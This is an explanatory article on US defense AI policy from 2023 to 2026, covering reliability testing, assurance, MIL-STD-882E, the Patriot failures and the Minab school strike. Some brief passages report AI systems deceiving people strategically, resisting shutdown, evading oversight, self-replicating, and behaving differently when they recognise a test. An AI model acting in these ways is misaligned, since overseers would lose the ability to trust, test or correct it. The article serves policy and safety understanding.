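# AI Safety as Reliability and Assurance in US Defense Policy, 2023–2025

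## Two meanings of "AI safety" and the institutions involved

From 2023 to 2025, the US Department of Defense worked to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into use across the armed forces, and its officials promised throughout that the systems would be safe. They mostly meant that a system would do its intended job dependably, that people in the chain of command could monitor it and switch it off, and that it had been tested enough for commanders and troops to rely on it. Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, for example, stressed trust and confidence in the technology at a Washington policy event in early 2024, according to Clark, in *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*. Many AI researchers use "safety" for a further worry, that a capable system may pursue aims its makers did not intend. That worry also appears in US government documents of the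 period, but defense officials usually did not mean it when they spoke of safety.

### Engineering safety and the AI safety field

For engineers, safety means reducing the risk of accidents to an acceptable level, since nothing that flies, burns fuel or carries explosives is free of risk. The Defense Department has practiced one form of this, called system safety, since the 1960s. A program's safety staff list the hazards that could cause death, injury or damage, rate each one by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, and change the design or the procedures to reduce the risk. An official then decides whether to accept the risk that remains. In this approach, the machine has no aims of its own, and accidents happen when it breaks, when people misuse it, or when it meets conditions that nobody foresaw.

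The AI safety field developed mostly outside the military, among academics, nonprofit groups and AI companies. Its members worry about malfunctions too, but also that a system may pursue the wrong goal very effectively, a danger with no close parallel in older machinery. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those settings what the model will do in situations unlike its training. The field calls a system that pursues unintended objectives "misaligned".

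The two concerns overlap, which is one reason the word "safety" causes confusion. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected to the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The center drew the usual distinction between safety, which concerns faults in the thing itself, as in aviation or nuclear power, and security, which concerns attackers. It argued that worrying only about misuse is like asking who is flying an airplane while ignoring the airplane's condition. Its examples of faults come from both traditions. One is an AI system that malfunctions while running an electricity grid, which any safety engineer would recognize. Another is the evidence that AI systems have already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. A defense official concerned only with the first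 kind of fault could still agree with nearly all of the essay.

### The actors and their powers

The Defense Department buys and uses AI. Its leaders can set binding rules for their personnel, decide which tests a system must pass before troops receive it, and write conditions into contracts, but they have no general power to regulate AI companies. President Trump gave the department a secondary title, the Department of War, in September 2025, but only Congress can formally rename it.

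The department's main office for AI policy was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in 2018 to move AI from development into operational use and to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO as a successor with a wider remit. CDAO absorbed that center, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists), the office of the Chief Data Officer, and Advana (a data analytics program). The merger was complete by June 2022, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*.

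In November 2024, Hicks approved a formal charter for the head of the office, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89* (2024). It made the officer the secretary's adviser on adopting data, analytics and AI "to generate competitive advantage". The officer also led the department's strategy and policy on AI assurance, which means producing arguments and evidence that a system meets its requirements, and developed methods for testing AI. The same official was therefore responsible for speeding AI into use and for setting the terms on which the military could trust it. The officer could issue department-wide policy, demand reports and buy technology, but had to send orders to the Army, Navy or Air Force through the civilian heads of those services. The charter lists no specific power to stop a service from fielding a system.

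In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief, which the Congressional Research Service calls an effective demotion. Supporters said the move would get technology from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought it signaled to the military that AI was no longer a priority. In the fall of 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's website now names only two of its leaders, though the department says existing programs continue.

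The Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

The National Security Council advises the president on foreign and defense policy and coordinates the departments that carry it out. It does not run weapons programs or test software. Its staff, under the National Security Advisor, negotiate the text of national security memoranda among the departments. Once the president signs a memorandum, the departments must follow it, as far as law and budgets allow.

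On the civilian side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), housed at NIST, in November 2023. AISI could test a company's model only with the company's consent, and it could not block a release. In June 2025 the department re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

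### The five ethical principles and the plan to apply them

The department's basic statement on the conduct of military AI is older than CDAO. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months drafting ethical principles, and the department adopted five in February 2020, for combat and noncombat uses alike. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives their wording, which comes to this:

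- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
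- Governable: engineers design a capability to fulfill its intended function, with the means to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

None of the five principles is called "safety". The word appears once, under "reliable", as one of three things to test, and only within the uses the department has defined. The principle closest to the AI safety field's concern is "governable", because a misaligned system would show unintended behavior, but the wording does not distinguish such a system from one with a faulty sensor.

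In the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board called a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security and recommended the five principles for that reason.

In June 2022 the department published a plan for applying these general principles, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Brooks summarizes its six tenets in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*. Governance means modern structures for continuous oversight, and warfighter trust means confidence based on training and testing. Under the tenet on the product and acquisition life cycle, staff identify and reduce risks from a system's conception through its use. Requirements validation checks that AI systems are "aligned with operational needs". Here "aligned" means fitting what commanders need and does not refer to aims a system might acquire in training. The remaining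 two tenets concern a shared understanding of responsible AI at home and abroad, and a workforce able to put it into practice.

A CDAO handout from the following month, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), said that programs should treat responsible AI "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements". Safety was already a familiar requirement with its own tests, while responsible AI was new and had yet to gain the same standing. CDAO staff were using "safety" in the engineering sense and evidently saw no need to explain it.

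In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the days of "equitable AI" were over and redefined responsible AI. The term would now mean "objectively truthful" systems that the department employs securely and within the law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### Executive Order 14110

The 2020 principles bound only the Defense Department. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order for the whole executive branch, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" became the administration's standard phrase in AI policy. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has 33 lettered entries of definitions, including "testbed" and "watermarking", but does not define "safe".

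The order comes closest to defining AI safety in the first of its eight guiding principles, that AI "must be safe and secure". This principle called for reliable, standardized evaluations and for ways to understand and reduce risks before systems were used. Testing, including monitoring after release, was to help ensure that systems "function as intended" and withstand misuse or dangerous modification. A defense test official would have had few objections to these aims. One of the order's main operative sections is titled "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI".

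Elsewhere, Biden's executive order went further by creating a category of "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, to make developers of these models report their training plans, their protections for the finished model and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST had written its testing guidance, those results had to cover the possibility that a model could replicate itself. The reporting rule initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing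 operations.

These provisions are good evidence that the White House knew of the AI safety field's concern and took it seriously enough to address it by executive order. However, they applied to companies. When Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws), he exempted AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category covering military and intelligence information systems.

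Biden ordered a separate memorandum for those systems, giving the National Security Advisor and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposal. The memorandum was to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with assurance and risk-management practices for uses that might affect "the rights or safety" of people. It was also to address how adversaries might use the technology. "Safety" in that passage means the safety of people whom a system might harm. Biden signed the resulting national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, about three months after the deadline for the proposal.

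The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not rescind the memorandum, but Trump gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind. Three days later he signed a second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published as "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required officials to identify everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American "AI dominance". CDAO's charter, then two months old, still cited the revoked order as the basis for one of the officer's titles. In January 2026, Hegseth quoted the new policy at the start of his AI strategy,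 a memorandum from the Department of War (2026).

The 2024 memorandum remained in force for more than a year after the order ended. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), and the accompanying *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2026) explicitly states that the 2024 memorandum is rescinded. He had issued an executive order on AI security a few days earlier. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the executive order and the new memorandum as a more cautious stance toward AI companies than the administration first took.

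### Timeline, January 2023 to June 2026

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (revised) |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* |
| 16 February 2023 | *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 November 2023 | Defense Department *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* |
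| 24 October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) |
| 18 November 2024 | Defense Department Directive 5105.89 |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 |
| 23 July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* |
| 14 August 2025 | Deputy Secretary of Defense memorandum on the realignment of CDAO |
| 5 September 2025 | Executive Order 14347 |
| 9 January 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* |
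| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on AI security |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |

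## Reliability, and why a reliable system can still be unsafe

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Engineers usually express it as a probability over a stated period or number of uses. A radio with 95% reliability for a 24-hour patrol has a 95% chance of working throughout the patrol if soldiers use it in the temperatures and dust its specification allows. The figure means little without the requirement, the conditions and the period. The department's "reliable" principle of 2020 was also limited to specified conditions, since it called for tests only within each system's defined uses.

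### Measuring reliability

For equipment that runs continuously, testers divide the operating hours by the number of failures to get the mean time between failures, m. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−t/m). A radio that fails once every 500 hours on average therefore has about a 95% chance of lasting through a 24-hour patrol. For systems that either work or fail at each use, such as a missile or an image classifier, testers run repeated trials and count the successes.

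Suppose a program office wants to show that a classifier identifies vehicles correctly at least 99% of the time. The simplest test is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the classifier only if it makes no mistake. A classifier with true reliability R gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability R multiplied by itself n times. The office wants a classifier that falls short of 99% to have only a small chance of slipping through, say 5%, which statisticians call 95% confidence. Setting that probability equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

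n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

For 99% reliability with 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the office needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, it needs 2,995. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials. If the office decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials to show 99% reliability.

The 95% confidence figure describes the test, not the probability that this particular classifier is good enough. The test can also reject good systems, because a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials.

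### When trials do not resemble use

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Testing a classifier on 299 photographs of the same tank in the same light is closer to one trial than to 299. Copies of a program also fail together. A thousand drones running the same model share its blind spots, so buying more drones provides no backup against them.

Suppose the classifier is 99% reliable in the conditions the office tested, but only 50% reliable in snow, which the trials left out. If 5% of missions take place in snow, its overall reliability is 96.6%, and it makes more than three times as many mistakes as the office expected from the trials.

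An adversary makes this much worse. Snow falls only on some days, but an enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of netting confuses the classifier will put that netting on every vehicle. The rare condition becomes the usual one, and reliability in this example falls to 50%. Another thousand trials of the old kind would not reveal the problem. Testers need people who try to defeat the system, and they need to test again as the enemy learns. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for systems that function against adaptive adversaries, and CDAO's test methods extend into monitoring after release. Even without an enemy, test results don't reliably predict performance in use if a model can recognize a test and behaves differently during one.

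### System safety and MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers start from possible accidents and work back to their causes. The Defense Department's standard practice for this work, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. It defines system safety as the use of engineering and management methods "to achieve acceptable risk" within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost (quoted in Fairley, Pyster and Squires, *System Safety*). A weapon's effectiveness enters these definitions only as a limit on how far a program can reduce risk.

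Safety staff look up each hazard's severity and probability in a matrix to find its level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

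A sixth level of probability, "eliminated", is for hazards that the designers have removed. In the 2012 text, an accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The category has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity rating as one that could kill everybody in a city.

The standard's example figure for "improbable" is less than one in a million over the life of an item. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly three million trials without an accident. Few programs could run that many, so safety engineers rely heavily on analysis and design. They first try to remove the hazard, then add guards or automatic cut-offs, and use warnings and training only when those are not enough. An official must accept the remaining risk before the program exposes people to it. High risks go to the service's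 top acquisition executive, serious ones to the executive in charge of a group of programs, and the rest to the program manager.

The E revision added techniques for software, which does not wear out and seldom has a failure history from which to estimate a probability. Staff combine the severity of the possible accident with how much control the software has to determine how much analysis and testing it needs. Software that acts on its own needs the most, and software that only informs a person's decision needs less. Requiring less is sensible when the person has the time and information to disagree with the software, but less so for a targeting aid whose users have neither.

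The standard covers hardware and software from design to disposal, but how much of it is mandatory depends on the contract. If a contract invokes the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety*. The department has amended the standard since 2012 but does not appear to have replaced it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to 27 September 2023, and that version is still labeled E, whereas a full revision would be labeled F.

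### Leveson's distinction and the Patriot failures

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. A reliable system meets its requirements, but it can still cause an accident if the people who wrote those requirements overlooked something.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software each behaved as their designers expected, but the combination caused the accident. Leveson therefore considers safety a property of the whole system, including its operators and procedures, that can't be established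 by testing the parts one at a time.

An unreliable system can also be safe. A missile whose motor never ignites is useless but poses little danger to its crew. Designers sometimes give up some reliability for safety, for example by making a machine stop whenever two sensors disagree.

The distinction between safety and reliability matters because reliability tests don't help find missing requirements. If the lander's requirements had included "do not shut off the engines in flight", it would have counted as unreliable, so a skeptic could say the distinction is only about wording. But someone has to think of that requirement before the accident, and hazard analysis is meant to find it.

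The Patriot, a US air-defense system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, has had accidents of both kinds. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In a 1992 report, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, but the computer could not store one tenth exactly, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. After the system had run continuously for roughly 100 hours, the error had grown to about a third of a second, enough to shift the radar's search area for the Scud by 687 meters. The radar found nothing there, so the battery did not fire.

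The Patriot's designers had expected a mobile system that would run for a few hours at a time against slower targets. The error hardly mattered under those conditions. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Patriot failed to perform reliably under conditions its designers had not planned for, and this was dangerous because its function was to protect people.

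In at least one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the loss of a British Tornado, the computer seems by contrast to have applied its rules as written. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado as it returned to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered such missiles from around the world and not only the threat in Iraq. It also criticized the Patriot crew's training and concluded that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

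In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, judged the Patriot's performance against enemy missiles in the campaign a success. It counted nine such engagements and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If every flight counts as a trial, the Patriots left friendly aircraft alone about 99.995% of the time. This overstates their reliability, because many flights never came near a battery. Three airmen died, yet a system with that success rate would pass the 2,995-trial test about 86% of the time.

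### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what munitions.

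The error seems to have begun with old data. Some time between 2013 and 2016, the school was fenced off from a neighboring military base, and satellite images showed a sports field and new public entrances. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still marked the building as military when it reached the command running the war, The New York Times (2026) reported in March, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

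Accounts differ on how much blame belongs to AI. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers who had only the outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. In October, Bloomberg reported that the department's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is openly hostile to the administration. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the investigators reportedly pointed to cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

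Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, explained the company's position in a television interview on 11 October, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

The Defense Department had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. In July, CNN reported that the department had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Without published findings, all public accounts of the cause rest on leaks and outside analysis.

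If the leaks are roughly right, Minab fits Leveson's argument closely. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed. The missiles hit the building planners had aimed at, but there was no check on the age of the information. A tool can meet all its requirements and still not flag a target last reviewed ten years ago, if nobody required it to. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for preventing civilian harm because militaries seldom request them.

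"Overreliance on AI" could mean that officers trusted a list other people had compiled because it appeared in impressive software, or that Maven itself raised the school's priority as a target. Each problem would need a different remedy, and the public evidence does not show which occurred. In either case, speed made the mistake harder to catch, since Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

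### Khlaaf and Myers West on risk thresholds

Ten months before the strike, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that the military was abandoning the discipline that should prevent such accidents. The paper, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. According to The Decoder, Maven, which the military used for targeting in the Iran war, included one such model, Anthropic's Claude.

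Khlaaf and Myers West begin by asking how safe is safe enough. An engineer can show that a system is acceptably safe only against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. That threshold depends on how much risk a society will tolerate in exchange for a benefit. This is a political judgment, which Khlaaf and Myers West think elected representatives and regulators should make after public debate.

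Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. He helped found the formal analysis of risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of living, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure the risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that even a real arms race did not require the United States to abandon its safety thresholds.

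Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set a threshold for AI, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have set their own instead. These groups justify fast military adoption by citing a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity's survival. They have also changed the meaning of engineering terms, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Some AI companies use the term for a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the catastrophe. An official who reads "safety case" in a company's document may assume that it meets the military meaning.

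The same change affects testing. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. But foundation model developers offer general benchmark scores and red-teaming results as evidence that their models are fit for military work. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize Task Force Lima, which the department set up to study generative AI, for evaluating general capabilities in this way instead of starting from established safety practice.

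As an example of real thresholds they give safety integrity levels, which engineers use for protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. The zero-failure formula gives a rough idea of the evidence needed to show the lower bound of each level by testing alone:

| Safety integrity level | Minimum reliability on demand | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 29 |
| 2 | 99% | 299 |
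| 3 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 29,956 |

A benchmark of a few hundred questions would reach level 2 at best, even if the model answered every one correctly and the questions closely resembled the military task.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that politicians find it easy to dismiss safety when people come to associate it with speculation about a machine's intentions. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as reliable power plants would. Such plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, the kind of work Vance was dismissing.

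### Comparison with existing practice

The most important objection is that a commander has to compare risks. Armies make targeting decisions with or without AI, and people make terrible mistakes when they do. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, using little or no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. If an AI-supported process killed half as many civilians as the old one while achieving the same military result, rejecting it for missing an absolute threshold would lead to more civilian deaths.

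Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI systems. They argue that AI systems fail in unpredictable ways that differ from human failures, so an average score can hide the errors that matter. They add that classical risk analysis dealt with machines such as reactors, whose work no human could do. The first point is a good reason to examine the kinds of failure as well as their number. The second seems weak for targeting, because people did that work before and would do it again if the department withdrew the software.

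Their own history also gives the objection some support. Starr based the upper limit for nuclear risk on the risks that people already accepted. In a 1969 article, he estimated that the public tolerates voluntary risks about a thousand times as high as imposed ones. This was a comparison with existing practice, but it is hardly reassuring about Minab, where the people at risk had not chosen the risk.

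In defense at least, the risk thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve are less firm and less democratic than their account suggests. The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, does not prohibit any level of risk outright. An official of sufficient rank can accept a high risk, with no public deliberation beforehand. Engineers working on munitions came up with the figure of one in a million for "improbable", and a committee adopted it. Unlike a benchmark score, however, the standard requires staff to list the hazards of a particular use and a named person to answer for accepting them.

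The charge of revisionism is also too broad. A company about to release a general-purpose model cannot know all its future uses, and it has good reason to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon. That check was not meant to show whether the model belongs in a targeting system and provides little evidence about it, so the mistake is to use it for that purpose. A defense buyer could ask for both this check and a separate test of the model's fitness for targeting.

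Comparing AI with existing practice is therefore sound in principle, but it requires data that the department has not published. The available evidence does not favor AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis, which the monitoring group Airwars published as *Maven's dawn*, covers early use in Somalia. It cannot show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, the year the department launched the project. But a claim that the software saves civilians would also need a better comparison. Lewis told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of its operations.

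The comparison must also include the number of strikes. If a process halves the error rate per strike but allows ten times as many strikes, it produces five times as many errors. In the first month of the Iran war, US and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets.

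## Assurance and "justified confidence"

Before troops receive an AI system, somebody has to decide that the evidence about it is good enough. CDAO called the work of producing and presenting that evidence assurance. Jon Elliott, then the office's head of testing, summarized its purpose in his August 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence".

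Evidence includes test results, records of where the training data came from and reports from users. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim. For example, a classifier's success in identifying thousands of vehicles in desert photographs supports a claim that it will work in European forests only if someone can explain why the change of scenery does not matter. AI systems need such arguments more than most machines do because, as Elliott noted, testers can cover only a fraction of the situations an AI system may meet, and generalizing from that fraction is difficult. "Confidence" here means a person's well-founded trust in a system. It differs from the 95% confidence of a statistical test, though a statistical result can be part of the evidence.

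Elliott's slides list the people who should have this confidence: troops, commanders, program managers, acquisition staff, regulators, taxpayers and international allies. CDAO repeated the list in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (February 2024). These people need to know different things. A commander needs to know when to use the system, while a program manager needs to know whether the contractor has delivered what the contract requires. An ally may have to decide whether to fly beside it. The list leaves out civilians who live where the military will use the system.

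CDAO wanted people to have justified confidence that systems "meet requirements and support mission through ethical action", which is different from confidence that they are harmless. The requirement for a weapon is usually to destroy something, so a missile that reliably kills the crew of the right tank could pass. A classifier that never flags anything would fail, even though it would lead no one to attack the wrong vehicle. The department's manual on operational tests of AI describes system safety as minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm", which implies that some harm is necessary.

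Confidence can also be too low. Elliott listed problems testers should look for, including people trusting a system too little and leaving it unused, and people trusting it too much and misusing it. Assurance is meant to match trust to performance, so it is broader than the traditional safety case that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, which covers only safety. A drawback of the broader scope is that the people who weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness are often the people who want to use it.

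### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO's most visible product for assurance was the *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a website of questions and software tools launched on 14 November 2023. The office called it "a voluntary process" in the announcement and acknowledged in the website's guide that the Toolkit had no legal or policy authority of its own.

A program team works through an assessment called SHIELD, whose six letters stand for six steps:

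1. Set foundations. The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and the harms that could result. It writes "statements of concern", short descriptions of risks or opportunities to track through the life of the project.
2. Hone operationalizations. It turns each concern into something it can measure.
3. Improve and innovate. It uses technical tools and design changes to reduce the risks.
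4. Evaluate progress. It measures the system against the benchmarks it chose.
5. Log for traceability. It checks the documentation and records lessons for other projects.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring. It watches the system in use for signs that performance is getting worse.

A team building a vehicle classifier might record the concern that it will mistake farm trucks for missile launchers. The team would then set a maximum error rate, add pictures of farm trucks to the training data, measure the rate and keep measuring it after release. CDAO's guide gives a related example for the "governable" principle. An object-detection team can add software that estimates how competent the model is to judge a given image, partly by recognizing images unlike those in its training data.

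The Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) helps the team identify concerns. It covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors, and how one risk can change another. In 2023, CDAO planned to work with NIST to develop it into a full risk management framework.

The Toolkit marks some questions as gates, which a team should settle before moving to the next stage, but each project defines its own gates, including the performance thresholds. The questions are sensible. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, for example, requires a team to consider how it will measure error rates and what it has done to keep them consistent in unusual cases. But no answer automatically counts as a failure, and a team can proceed even if it is dissatisfied with its answers.

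The Toolkit did have some indirect force. Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to show that they have plans for following the five ethical principles, and CDAO offered the Toolkit as a way to show this. The manual on operational tests also refers testers to the Toolkit for details on evaluating those principles.

### Four categories of tests and the JATIC software

CDAO divided its advice on testing into four frameworks. The examples in the table apply them to a classifier that detects military vehicles in drone images.

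| Category | What testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data, by themselves | How often it confuses a tank with a tractor |
| Systems integration | Reliability, function, security and compatibility inside a larger system | Whether its results reach the analyst's screen on time |
| Human systems integration | Whether it helps people understand a situation, decide and act | Whether analysts notice its mistakes |
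| Operational | Realistic missions against realistic adversaries | Whether a unit finds camouflaged vehicles during an exercise |

A model can do well in one category and fail in another. High accuracy on stored images helps little if the video link compresses the picture until the details disappear, or if analysts stop looking at anything the software has not flagged. Elliott recommended smaller and more frequent operational tests in varied settings. Testers cannot anticipate every failure, so he also wanted designs that fail gracefully.

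The frameworks are optional guidance. CDAO wrote them mainly for working-level testers with no training in AI, and hoped to get them to "an ~80-90% solution". Its staff had learned from supporting real programs that teams almost always split their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, so they should hold some back. They had also learned that the measures teams start with will not be the right ones. CDAO also found that AI made the old question of how much testing is enough harder to answer.

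The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a CDAO program that supplies software for the model category only. CDAO reasoned that tools for testing models would be useful across many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular system. The program initially focused on models that classify images or detect objects in them. A team installs the software libraries, connects its model and a set of labeled images, and runs the tests it needs. One library, from IBM, tests the model on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Another, from the defense contractor MORSE Corp, checks the labels for mistakes.

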